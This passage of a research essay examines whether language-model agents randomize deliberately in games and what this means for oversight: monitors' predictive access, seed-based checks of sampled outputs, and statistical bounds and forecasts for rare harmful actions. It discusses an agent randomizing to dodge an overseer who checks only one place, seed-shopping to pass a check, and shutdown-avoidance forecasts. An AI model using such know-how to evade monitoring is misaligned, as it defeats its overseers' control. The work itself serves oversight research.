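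An overseer doesn't always need to settle this dispute. To decide which of the crash investigator's reports a person should check, the overseer only needs to know that reports with low agreement are wrong more often. But if the agent writes that the database is certainly to blame, whether it was honest depends on what it believed when it wrote the report, and a frequency of 70 percent over 100 runs doesn't establish that.

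## Experiments that tell the readings apart

How often an agent makes each choice is, by itself, consistent with almost any reading of its randomness. An experimenter can learn more by changing one thing at a time, such as an opponent's payoffs or the wording of a prompt, and checking whether the frequency changes, because the readings then imply different results.

| Reading | What the mix should follow | Repeated choices on one fixed prompt |
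|---|---|---|
| Deliberate strategy | The opponent's payoffs | Vary, with each draw independent of the last |
| Hidden reasons | The hidden details | Stop varying once the experimenter fixes the details |
| Noise | The agent's own payoffs and the temperature | Vary, with costly errors rarer than cheap ones |
| Observer's belief | What the observer knows | No prediction, since the belief isn't the agent's |
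| Agent's own uncertainty | The evidence about which option is better | Settle on one option as the evidence gets clearer |

Some of the predictions overlap. For example, Harsanyi's players also respond to their opponent's payoffs, and an agent that expects careless opponents will respond to its own payoffs.

An agent can also fail to play a strategic mix in two ways. It may select the wrong odds, for example by playing Top more often as the prize for Top grows. Or it may select the right odds but fail to implement them, for example if it works out that it should play Left a quarter of the time and then plays Right in every run. Foster designed a study that measures selection and implementation separately.

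### One task with an opponent and one without

Foster tested three open-weight models (Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each model played asymmetric matching pennies in both roles, with Row's prize multiplier $k$ set to 2, 4 and 8. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time at every $k$, and Column plays Left with probability $1/k$. Only Row's prize changes, so if Row reacts to $k$, it is reacting to its own payoffs, and if Column reacts, it is reacting to its opponent's.

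The open-weight models answered each of the 12 versions of a game described earlier 40 times, and the commercial models answered each 10 times. With three base prizes, each pooled share for one role and one value of $k$ is based on 1,440 replies from an open-weight model or 360 from a commercial one. All six models played with reasoning, and the open-weight models also gave immediate answers at several temperatures. In another condition, the models could choose whether to call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and how to use the number.

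The other task had no opponent and no prizes. The prompt gave the model instructions to choose one letter with probability $\pi$ and the other with probability $1-\pi$, for nine values of $\pi$ from 1/100 to 99/100. Because the prompt set the odds, any systematic deviation from them is a failure of implementation.

### Whose payoffs move the choices

With reasoning and no tool, all six models responded to their own prize when playing Row. They played Top about half the time at $k = 2$ and almost always at $k = 8$. Five had already reached 97 percent at $k = 4$, while Gemini was at 64 percent.

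The effect is in the direction the noise reading predicts, but it is too large. If two equally precise players have correct expectations about each other, the logit model predicts Top at most about 68 percent of the time at $k = 4$, whatever their precision. The models' choices look more like nearly exact best responses to a mistaken forecast. A Row player who thinks Column is equally likely to play Left or Right should play Top every time when $k$ is above 2.

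Foster found this kind of reasoning in a random sample of 68 replies. Qwen3.8 treated Column's actions as equally likely in five of its six replies as Row. Gemini's forecasts depended on its role. As Row, it judged in eight of ten replies that Column would play Left often enough to make Top the better choice. As Column, it predicted in all ten replies that Row would go for the large prize, and it chose Right. If that prediction was correct, Gemini should have expected Right when it played Row, and chosen Bottom.

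Column's choices are a more direct test of the strategy reading, because Column's own payoffs never change.

| | Left at $k=4$ | Left at $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 25% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 47.4% | 46.9% |

As Column, five of the six models played Left about half the time at $k = 2$ and less often at $k = 4$, as a strategic player should. But a Column player who expects Row to chase the prize would also move toward Right. The equilibrium share of Left halves between $k = 4$ and $k = 8$, yet only Luna's share fell by more than three percentage points. Nemotron hardly reacted to $k$ because, as Column, it nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Statistical tests rejected the equilibrium odds for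 every model in both roles at both $k = 4$ and $k = 8$.

Haiku and Gemma 4 looked most like players using a mixed strategy. Their Column choices varied even when the prompt was identical. Two Haiku replies to the same prompt matched 69 percent of the time at $k = 4$ and 73 percent at $k = 8$, compared with 62.5 and 78.1 percent for two players who follow the equilibrium. An overseer who saw only the choices might well conclude that Haiku was randomizing on purpose.

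The reasoning in the replies suggests instead that the choice varied because the model sometimes wrote an argument for one action and sometimes for the other. In all 30 sampled Column replies, it worked through the equilibrium mix and then argued for one action. It cited Right's larger weight in the equilibrium when it chose Right, and when it chose Left it broke what it took to be a tie by picking the action with higher combined earnings. That process would not keep the share of Left near $1/k$, which may be why the share barely moved when $k$ doubled. In one Row reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

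This evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice, the text for Haiku includes only a summary of its reasoning, and Foster drew up the categories after looking at the replies. But the reasoning and the unchanged frequencies support the same reading.

### Fixing the prompt and raising the temperature

Like Gemma 4, other models followed the order of the list when their options were tied. At $k = 2$, all six models in Foster's study chose the first-listed action as Row in more than 96 percent of their replies. At higher values of $k$ the order mattered less, but most choices were still nearly pure. In 65 of the 72 versions with $k = 4$ or $k = 8$, Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies.

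The even split at $k = 2$ therefore disappears once the prompt is fixed, as the hidden-reasons reading predicts. But a position in a list triggers the choice without being a reason for it.

Simulated opinion polls show the same pattern. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer survey questions as various imaginary people. They put the same question to the same imaginary person 50 times, and in 57 percent of cases all 50 answers were identical. Varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and where the person's description appeared restored some variety and moved the pooled answers closer to those of real respondents. The average error fell from 0.46 to 0.36, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Varying only spaces, punctuation and an opening phrase had almost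 no effect.

Some details suppress variation instead, and the names of the actions alone can change how random an agent looks. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of four open-weight models play 50-round games against each other. In the prisoners' dilemma, the three larger models cooperated in every round when they answered without reasoning. When the actions were called Circle and Square instead of Cooperate and Defect, cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 percent, though the incentives were the same.

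The models' immediate answers in Foster's game look much more like noise. Qwen3.8 gave the same answer at least 95 percent of the time on 122 of the 216 versions of the game at temperature 0.25, but on only 2 at temperature 1.25. The extra variation pushed choices toward an even split, even where the equilibrium was elsewhere. As Column at $k = 8$, Gemma 4 played Left 28.1 percent of the time at temperature 0.25 and 31.7 percent at 1.5, further from the equilibrium of 12.5 percent.

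Even so, in the quantal response model players make an error less often when it loses them more, and this noise doesn't quite fit that pattern. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8 played Top 65 percent of the time at both $k = 4$ and $k = 8$, although playing Bottom by mistake loses more at 8 if Column behaves the same way. Nemotron's immediate answers also hardly changed with the prize. Payoffs had little influence on which action these two models favored, although temperature clearly affected how much their choices varied.

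### Models that know the odds and don't produce them

When the prompt stated the odds, the models nearly always chose the likelier letter. When they reasoned first, Haiku, Gemini, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 did so in every reply with unequal odds. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 such replies, but following the instructions would have produced about 166. Reasoning often moved the models further from their targets. Qwen3.8 missed the nine targets by an average of 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first.

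Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had already found this pattern in eight earlier models. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 45 percent and "0" otherwise, it answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. Raising the temperature to the maximum of 2 made almost no difference. When asked to choose between two words with equal probability, the model strongly preferred some words to others, such as "sun" to "moon", but lowering the requested probability of "sun" to 49 percent made it choose "moon" every time.

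In one of Yang and Zhang's tests, a fragment of genetic material matches two genes equally well, and the lab has already assigned 1,000 fragments to gene A and 1,500 to gene B. To preserve the proportions, a model should assign each ambiguous fragment to A with probability 40 percent. All five models they tested worked out this probability, but then almost always chose B. An agent that processed thousands of fragments this way would make gene B look more active than it is, even though the reasoning in its logs would look correct.

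Jang and colleagues compared how accurately GPT-4o samples from given odds with how accurately it describes them. They gave the model five sets of odds and tried eight prompts that asked for one draw per call, including prompts that pointed out its bias or walked it through a sampling procedure. The average error was between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked the model to describe the whole distribution in a single reply, the error was 0.03.

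Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem because the model's scores can be too far apart. On some targets, the top two options were more than 14 points apart. A 70/30 split requires a gap of $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, after the scores are divided by the temperature. Reducing a gap of 14 to that size takes a temperature of nearly 17, and the service allowed at most 2.

Training after pretraining seems to widen the gap. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of its training. Its average error was 0.24 after pretraining and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over the next three stages. More pretraining on other text didn't have this effect on a Qwen model. Rewarding a model for the single best answer plausibly teaches it to give that answer every time, though the study didn't isolate which part of the later training was responsible.

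An agent with an adversary can choose the right mix of actions and still be easy to exploit if it fails to carry out that mix. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers. The prompt warned of an adaptive attacker and said to inspect each server with equal probability. An attacker would succeed 75 percent of the time against a patrol that did this. But over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70 percent of the time and server D only 0.1 percent of the time, so an attacker who learned this pattern and targeted D would succeed 99.9 percent of the time. The other two models were nearly as easy to exploit.

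### Records that look random only in total

A model that can see its earlier choices might correct its frequencies as it goes. Foster tested this by having each model make ten decisions in a row under the same stated odds, with a list of its past choices in the prompt. At even odds, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49 and 55 percent of the time.

These five models did this by alternating, switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, where a fair coin would switch in half. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, although ten fair coin tosses split evenly only about a quarter of the time. When the odds were one in three, 44 of its 48 sequences contained the named letter exactly three times. Gemma 4 was matching a fixed count, so someone who knew the count could often have predicted its last few choices with certainty.

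Yang and Zhang saw the same correction when they asked for two answers in one reply. When the chance of "1" was just under one half, Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always answered "0" first and then "1". Gu and colleagues found that a model with a full list of its past draws covered the numbers from 0 to 9 fairly evenly but tended to jump away from the number it had just picked. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) concludes more generally that apparent skill at producing many random numbers in one reply comes from conditioning on the earlier ones.

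In a game, this kind of balance does not protect a player from steady losses. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also had their models play ordinary matching pennies, with a prompt that stated the 50/50 equilibrium. The three larger models came very close to even frequencies, but mostly by alternating. At temperature 0, the two copies alternated in sync, so the player who wanted to match kept winning. With two of the models, that player won all 50 rounds, although both players' frequencies were exactly at the equilibrium and the loser had the entire history and the instruction to mismatch.

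Foster cites an earlier version of this work as showing that models choose one action almost every time in matching pennies. In the revised version, only the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, drifts toward one action. The two studies therefore disagree less about frequencies than they seem to, and both found choices that an attentive opponent could predict. The models also had different information, since Foster's players made a single choice and had no earlier choices to alternate with.

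### Giving a model a source of randomness

The random-number tool nearly eliminated the implementation problem. When Foster stated the odds, every model called the tool in at least 99 percent of decisions, and the average error fell from between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points to between 0.9 and 3.0. Perfect implementation would still show an error of 1.3 to 2.5 points in samples of this size. The models typically chose the named letter if the number was below $\pi$, which is the correct procedure.

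Results were more mixed in the game, where the models also had to decide whether to use chance and with what odds. The table shows how often each model played Top at $k = 8$ with and without the tool, and how often it called the tool in those decisions. The last two columns give an opponent's estimated gain over its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and every version of the game.

| Model | Top, no tool | Top, with tool | Called the tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
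|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95% | 55% | 98% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 58% | 80% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 53% | 92% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99% | 74% | 55% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 78% | 38% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 99% | 1% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

Some models used the tool less as the prize rose. Gemma 4 called it in 98 percent of its decisions at $k = 2$, where its options were worth the same if the opponent chose evenly, but in only 7 percent at $k = 4$ and $k = 8$. Gemini called it in every decision at $k = 2$ and in 38 percent at $k = 8$. A Bayesian player with a mistaken forecast would do the same, because it has no reason to flip a coin once one option looks better. These models therefore seem to have used chance to break ties rather than to stay unpredictable.

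Calling the tool didn't guarantee good odds either. Nemotron drew a number in more than 90 percent of decisions, but as Column it played Left 31 percent of the time at $k = 8$ instead of 12.5 percent. Gemini drew a number in 80 percent of its Column decisions at $k = 4$ and played Left in only 3.6 percent. These are failures of selection, because both models had shown in the other task that they could carry out odds once they had them.

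Haiku's play with the tool is the best evidence for the strategy reading in these experiments. It played Top 50 to 55 percent of the time for all three prizes, and as Column its use of Left fell from 51 to 28 to 11 percent, close to the equilibrium's 50, 25 and 12.5. It ignored its own prize and based its mix on its opponent's payoffs, and a separate generator made each draw. The prompt didn't mention equilibrium, although its offer of a random number may have been a hint. Without the tool, Haiku played Top 95 percent of the time at $k = 8$. An overseer who tested it only without the tool would have missed that it could choose a sensible mix.

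To estimate the opponent's gain, Foster divided each prompt's replies in half, used one half to find the opponent's best action, and measured what that action earned against the other half. This avoids counting lucky guesses as skill. For Haiku and Luna with the tool, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the commercial models gave only ten replies per version, so the opponent had only five to learn from. The data are consistent with a gain of up to 14 percent against Haiku and 18.5 percent against Luna for an opponent who knew the true odds for every prompt.

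A tool's randomness also depends on its seed. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run their own code to draw random numbers. The code was usually fine, but the draws were far from uniform, apparently because the environment started its generator from the same seed in each call. The draws improved only when the prompt told the models to set the seed themselves, for example from the clock, and Gemini 2.5 didn't always do so.

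### Making randomness out of text

Misaki and Akiba (2025) report in *String Seed of Thought* that a model can do without the tool if it is told to write a random-looking string and then compute a choice from it. One common method is to add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For example, the codes for "a9X" are 97, 57 and 88, which add up to 242, and dividing 242 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2. If 0 means rock, 1 means paper and 2 means scissors, the model plays scissors.

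The characters don't need to be perfectly random. If their codes are independent and each is odd 70 percent of the time instead of 50, the sum of five codes is odd 50.5 percent of the time, because the biases largely cancel.

When an ordinary prompt told GPT-4o to choose tails with a 70 percent chance, it chose tails every time. The string method reduced the distance from the target by 92 percent. Two models that reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, came close to the accuracy of a standard pseudorandom generator. In rock-paper-scissors, a model using the method roughly broke even over 100-round matches against ten programs built to find patterns in an opponent's play. A model told only to choose randomly did worse, and one allowed to use any strategy lost consistently.

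This seems to contradict Jang and colleagues, whose step-by-step sampling procedure failed with GPT-4o as well. The results probably differ because the randomness came from different sources. Their procedure relied on the model to produce one random number, and the model picks some numbers far more often than others. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. The string method combines many small, partly random choices. So a model can implement a mix without outside help, but in these experiments it did so because the prompt told it how. None of Foster's models reliably found such a method on its own.

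### Deciding to randomize against an opponent who learns

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, removed the implementation problem to study selection alone. Two players each have seven horses, numbered by speed, and race them one against one, using each horse once. The faster horse wins a point, and a tie splits it. The equilibrium is to pick at random from the remaining horses, which isn't obvious from the rules. Before every race, the system privately suggested a randomly chosen horse to each model, so a model could randomize just by taking the suggestion.

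Yang then compared whether a model's choices were better explained by it mostly following the suggestions or by it ignoring them. Of five models from 2025, the two weaker ones, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, ignored the suggestions no matter how the prompt described the game. The stronger ones followed them mainly when the prompt stated that uniform randomizing is the equilibrium. They also stopped randomizing against weak opponents and instead exploited those opponents' habits.

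That last finding fits the strategy reading better than it may appear to, because random play only breaks even against a predictable opponent, and a good player should abandon it when there is a pattern to exploit. Noise of a fixed size wouldn't disappear when the opponent became predictable. But each pair of models played only ten tournaments, and the measure could miss some deliberate randomizing, because a model that randomized by its own method would look as if it were ignoring the suggestions.

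The study's results also differ from Foster's on how much prompting models need to randomize. Haiku and Luna drew random numbers in most of their game decisions although nobody had told them the equilibrium. They are newer than Foster's models and had a simpler game to solve, and either difference could explain the result.

Yang and Zhang also tried a one-shot version of matching pennies with stakes of \$1.50 on Heads and \$1 on Tails. In equilibrium, the player who wants to match plays Heads 40 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 consistently played the action with the higher equilibrium probability, much as Qwen3.8 did as Column in Foster's game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 followed neither that rule nor the equilibrium. Changing a stake in this game changes both players' payoffs, so the results can't show whose payoffs the models were responding to. When the researchers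 described a similar game as a start-up competing with an established company, the models mostly tried to outguess the rival, and their choices became erratic.

A one-time game is a weak test of whether a model randomizes strategically. If a stranger has no record of a player's choices and will never meet the player again, the Bayesian argument applies, and the player loses nothing by taking the action that looks best. The nearly pure play in Foster's game is therefore not a clear mistake, except that the forecasts behind it were often wrong. Play in the security patrol is harder to justify, because the prompt described an attacker who adapts.

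Repeated play didn't help the older models either. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 12 games that have only a mixed equilibrium, gave the actions neutral names and told the models to maximize their total payoff over 50 rounds. No model came near the equilibrium in any game. At temperature 0, Llama-3-8B settled into a fixed pair of actions by the second round in five of the games, and one side lost every remaining round without changing its choice. The models date from 2024 and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the agents that companies deploy now.

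Foster's models are current, but the commercial ones are not their makers' strongest, and the dollars in the prompts were imaginary. The horse races suggest that larger models may choose better odds, but they don't automatically follow those odds more accurately. Gu and colleagues found that more advanced Gemini models still failed to draw evenly. An agent trained for many rounds against adaptive opponents might choose better odds and follow them more accurately, but none of these studies tested one.

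The opponents were strangers, attackers, simple programs or copies of the model itself. Unlike an overseer, none of them could read the agent's reasoning before it acted, run the same prompt a thousand times or change the model's training when its choices were too easy to predict.

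## How much a monitor can predict

A choice that looks random to an opponent who sees only past moves may be quite predictable to a monitor who sees more. In a hypothetical example, an agent writes some reasoning and then grants or refuses a refund. Half of its customers have a clean account history, and it grants 70 percent of their requests and 30 percent of everyone else's. Anyone who reads its reasoning can predict the decision 97 percent of the time. The table shows how often a monitor would guess a single decision correctly with different kinds of access.

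| What the monitor has | What the monitor still can't tell | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Past outputs | Anything about this particular request | 50% |
| The full prompt, and experience of similar ones | What the agent will write and decide | 70% |
| The visible reasoning, as the agent writes it | Whether the agent will act as its reasoning suggests | 97% |
| The exact odds for this prompt, from the model's output probabilities | How the draw will come out | 70% |
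| The odds and the seed, on a reproducible system | Nothing | 100% |

The monitor can estimate the overall rate from past outputs. A thousand decisions give an estimate accurate to within about three percentage points, and more decisions would narrow that margin, but the monitor would still guess individual decisions correctly only 50 percent of the time.

Reading the prompt raises the monitor's accuracy to 70 percent, if the monitor knows that the account history matters. Most of the randomness remains. When the variance is split into variance within prompts and variance across them, the history accounts for only 0.04 of the total 0.25.

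A monitor who knows the odds are 70/30 can do no better than guess the likelier decision every time. Totals are much easier to predict. Out of 1,000 requests from customers with a clean history, the agent will usually grant between 670 and 730. That range is precise enough for a company setting its refund budget, but not for an overseer worried about one very large payment.

Visible reasoning helps a monitor most in predicting a single action, but it appears so late that the monitor may have only a moment to block the action and could not have predicted it the day before. Visible reasoning may also become less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models for the UK AI Security Institute and found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let monitors catch agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

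If an agent answers with a single token, the model's output probabilities give the exact odds of each answer in one calculation. If the agent reasons first, the odds are an average over all the reasoning it might write, so in practice the monitor has to estimate them by sampling many runs.

### Checking a draw against its seed

The seed fixes the draw itself. Most modern software for running language models, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues explain in *DiFR* (2025), draws a random amount $g_i$ for every token $i$ and picks the token with the highest value of

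$$z_i + T g_i,$$

where $z_i$ and $T$ are the score and temperature from the softmax formula. The amounts come from a distribution, the Gumbel distribution, that makes each token win exactly as often as that formula requires.

Suppose "grant" has a score of 0.85 and "refuse" has a score of 0, which gives odds of 70/30 at temperature 1. If the seed produces the amounts 0.2 and 1.5, the totals are 1.05 and 1.5, and the software picks "refuse". Anyone with the seed and the scores can do this sum beforehand. (The random amounts enter the sum just as private payoffs do in Harsanyi's theorem, but they give the agent no reason to refuse.)

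The monitor also needs to reproduce the scores, which rounding differences can prevent. These differences rarely change any given token, but when an agent writes hundreds of tokens, it is more likely that at least one will change.

Some recent systems remove these differences. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that all scores and tokens matched exactly in 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU. Across two types of GPU, the scores differed by about one part in ten million. *CoRun* (2026) describes a test with a fixed seed in which three models each answered 32 prompts, first one at a time and then all together. The tokens were identical both ways, although no answer was longer than eight tokens.

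Karvonen and colleagues designed a check for systems that are not exactly reproducible, intended for customers who pay a provider to run a model and want to know that it was run as promised. The customer, or someone the customer trusts, recomputes the scores at every position in the finished text, given the text before it, and adds the random amounts from the shared seed. The token with the highest total is the one the provider should have produced. If the provider's token has a total only slightly below the highest, rounding is a good explanation, but a large gap means something else happened.

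In tests on three open-weight models, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Where a token differed, a provider computing honestly could typically have produced only two or three different tokens at that position.

Checking a past run is much easier than predicting a new one. The checker starts from the provider's real text at each position, so one mismatch doesn't affect the next comparison. A monitor who generates the text in advance can't correct it this way. If 98 percent of tokens matched and mismatches were independent, the chance of getting through 200 tokens without a mismatch would be about 2 percent. On an ordinary system, then, the seed is more useful for auditing past runs than for predicting new ones.

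With the seed, a monitor can also check a single choice, which it can't do with probabilities alone. Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of approving a certain kind of payment, and it approves one that goes to a friend of the person who runs the server. If the monitor knows only the odds, nothing about the approval is suspicious. If it also has the seed, it can work out whether the draw produced an approval.

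Karvonen and colleagues showed how a check can fail if it doesn't use the seed and only measures how probable the provider's tokens were on average. They ran a compressed, lower-quality version of a model and adjusted its temperature until this average matched the original's. The check then did little better than chance at detecting the substitution, while the seed-based check still detected it.

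Without such tricks, the seed-based check detected one form of compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes took longer to detect. A change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 took a few thousand tokens, and for one of the three models the check couldn't detect it reliably when the honest runs came from a mixture of hardware. If the provider won't share the seed, Karvonen and colleagues recommend using average probabilities instead, which requires roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect some problems.

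A matching seed does not prove that the draw was fair, because someone may have chosen the seed. If each seed has a 30 percent chance of approving the payment, a person who tries ten seeds has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one that does. The overseer should therefore fix the seed, or the rule that generates it, before the request arrives.

The overseer also needs a separate record of any random numbers the agent gets from a tool. The sampling seed determines the program the agent writes, but if that program takes its own seed from the clock, its output depends on when it runs.

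### When an agent expects its odds to be found out

Everything above treats the agent's odds as given, but an agent that randomizes deliberately may choose different odds if it expects somebody to learn them. Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, built a theory of mixed strategies on this possibility. In their model, each player has a private belief about how likely the opponent is to discover the player's mixed strategy. An opponent who discovers it learns the odds but not the result of the draw.

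Take matching pennies, where Ann wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. She plays Heads with probability $s$, and thinks that Bob will find out $s$ with probability $t$. If he does, he picks the better reply, and she expects $-|2s-1|$. If he doesn't, he plays Heads with probability $p$, and she expects $(2s-1)(2p-1)$. Her overall expected payoff is

$$-t\,|2s-1| + (1-t)(2s-1)(2p-1).$$

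Ann can lean toward the side that Bob favors, and the more she leans, the more she wins from a Bob who doesn't know her odds. But she also loses more to a Bob who does. For each unit of $|2s-1|$, she gains $(1-t)|2p-1|$ and pays $t$. An even mix is therefore strictly best when

$$|2p-1| < \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

If the inequality goes the other way, she should always play Bob's favored side. Odds such as 60/40 are never strictly best.

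| Chance that Bob finds out ($t$) | An even mix is strictly best when $p$ is between |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.495 and 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 0.444 and 0.556 |
| 0.25 | 0.333 and 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

When $t$ is 0.1 and $p$ is 0.52, always playing Heads has an expected payoff of −0.064, so the fair coin is better. When $p$ is 0.6, the expected payoff rises to 0.08, so Ann should always play Heads. Once $t$ is above one half, she should toss a fair coin whatever Bob would otherwise do.

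The inequality also covers the earlier case where Ann expects an uninformed Bob to toss a fair coin. At $p = 1/2$ it holds for any positive $t$, which solves her indifference problem.

Reny and Robson proved a general version for almost all two-player games. In these games, any equilibrium that meets a technical condition called regularity is close to an equilibrium of the game with private beliefs about being found out, where almost every player has a single best strategy. A mixed strategy then combines two of the readings, deliberate randomizing and the opponent's uncertainty about which odds the player has picked.

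How much of each there is depends on the game. Suppose two agents each earn 2 if both use tool A, 1 if both use tool B, and nothing if they use different tools. The game has a mixed equilibrium in which each uses A one third of the time. But an agent does best by always using A if the other can find out its choice, because the other can then use A too, and randomizing would only make its choice harder to match.

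If the agents' private estimates of the chance of being found out are spread evenly between 0 and 10 percent, there is an equilibrium in which those with estimates above about 6.9 percent always use A and the rest always use B. About 31 percent use A, close to the one third in the original game. No agent randomizes, and each agent's choice is unpredictable to the other only because the other doesn't know its estimate.

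In Foster's game, by contrast, Row mixes deliberately when Column knows its odds, and Row benefits from Column knowing them. With $k = 4$, Row gets 1 from always playing Top, because Column replies with Right, and 1 from always playing Bottom, because Column replies with Left. But if Row plays Top slightly less than half the time, Column still prefers Left, and Row's expected payoff is almost 2.5, compared with 1.75 in the ordinary equilibrium.

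This also distinguishes between two motives for randomizing. A Row player who wants to be safe against anything Column might do should play Top a quarter of the time, as calculated earlier. A Row player who expects Column to learn the odds and then pursue its own interests should play Top about half the time.

An overseer who can run a copy of an agent many times is well placed to learn its odds, so a well-informed agent should assume that $t$ is high. If the two are opponents, this gives the agent more reason to randomize. For example, the agent might want to cut a corner in one of two places when the overseer can check only one. The overseer's better access to the odds could then make the agent's individual choices harder to predict.

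Access to the draw has a different effect, because randomizing doesn't protect an agent whose draw is visible, just as it doesn't protect a poker player with a tell. If an agent and its overseer want the same result, as in the game with two tools, inspection encourages definite and predictable choices.

In the model, the agent's behavior depends on its own estimate of $t$, which an overseer can vary. In a game like matching pennies, the overseer could tell the agent in the prompt that the opponent has seen a record of how often it chose each side in the past, and in other runs that the opponent knows nothing. If the agent favors one side when it expects no one to know and mixes evenly when it expects to be found out, that supports the strategy reading. A failure to mix would be weaker evidence against that reading, because most of the models in Foster's study could not follow stated odds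 without a random-number tool.

### What a clean test rules out

For harmful actions, the overseer often cares less about the next run than about whether the action will ever happen. Suppose an agent has completed $n$ independent test runs without leaking a file. If its true rate of leaking is $r$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

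because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the overseer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. In other words, if the rate were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance.

If an agent completes 1,000 runs without a leak, the overseer can only bound its leak rate at about 0.3 percent. That is a weak guarantee for a widely used agent, because a rate of 0.3 percent would mean 3,000 leaks in a million uses. An agent that leaks once in 10,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a leak, but it will leak about 100 times in a million uses. The overseer needs about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one in 10,000, and about three million to lower it to one in a million. A single leak in 1,000 runs raises the bound from 0.3 to about 0.47 percent.

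The runs also have to be independent. If a developer runs a reproducible system 1,000 times with the same prompt and seed, the last 999 runs only repeat the first. Reproducibility lets a monitor check a draw, but it also makes these repeats useless as a test.

Using new seeds solves only part of the problem. One agent might leak with probability 1 in 10,000 on every prompt, while another always leaks on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. Both have the same average rate. If an overseer tries 1,000 different prompts 100 times each, the first agent should leak about ten times in those 100,000 runs and is almost certain to be caught, but the second still has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record. If the overseer then puts $n = 100{,}000$ into the formula, the bound comes out at 3 in 100,000, when the true rate is 10 in 100,000. For an agent of this second kind, $n$ should be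 the number of different prompts.

### Forecasting behavior that no test has shown

A clean run still contains some information about how close the agent came to misbehaving. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information to forecast risks from small tests. For each prompt, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's output will show the unwanted behavior. It may be one in a million for one prompt and one in a hundred for another, even if neither has produced a bad output yet.

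Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues tried to predict how high those probabilities would be in a larger set of prompts. They fitted a line to the ten highest in the test, using a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. When the line fits, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\ln p$ by the same factor, where $p$ is the elicitation probability that the riskiest prompts reach.

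Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. As prompts become ten times rarer, $-\ln p$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 has a probability of at least 0.046, and one in 100,000 has at least 0.13. An evaluator who tests 1,000 prompts can thus predict the existence of a prompt that would elicit the behavior about one time in eight.

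Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prompts asked Claude models from 2024 for instructions for making dangerous substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the test prompts had an average error of a factor of about 250.

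The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate gives developers false confidence. The simpler method underestimated the risk in 72 percent of cases and the tail method in 34 percent.

They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of developer instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They then forecast the highest probability of choosing the bad action. When no instructions in the test had pushed this probability above one half, the forecasts were off by 0.14 on average. An error of that size could put a true probability of 0.6 at 0.46, hiding the fact that some instructions make the bad action more likely than not. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what an agent does in a long task.

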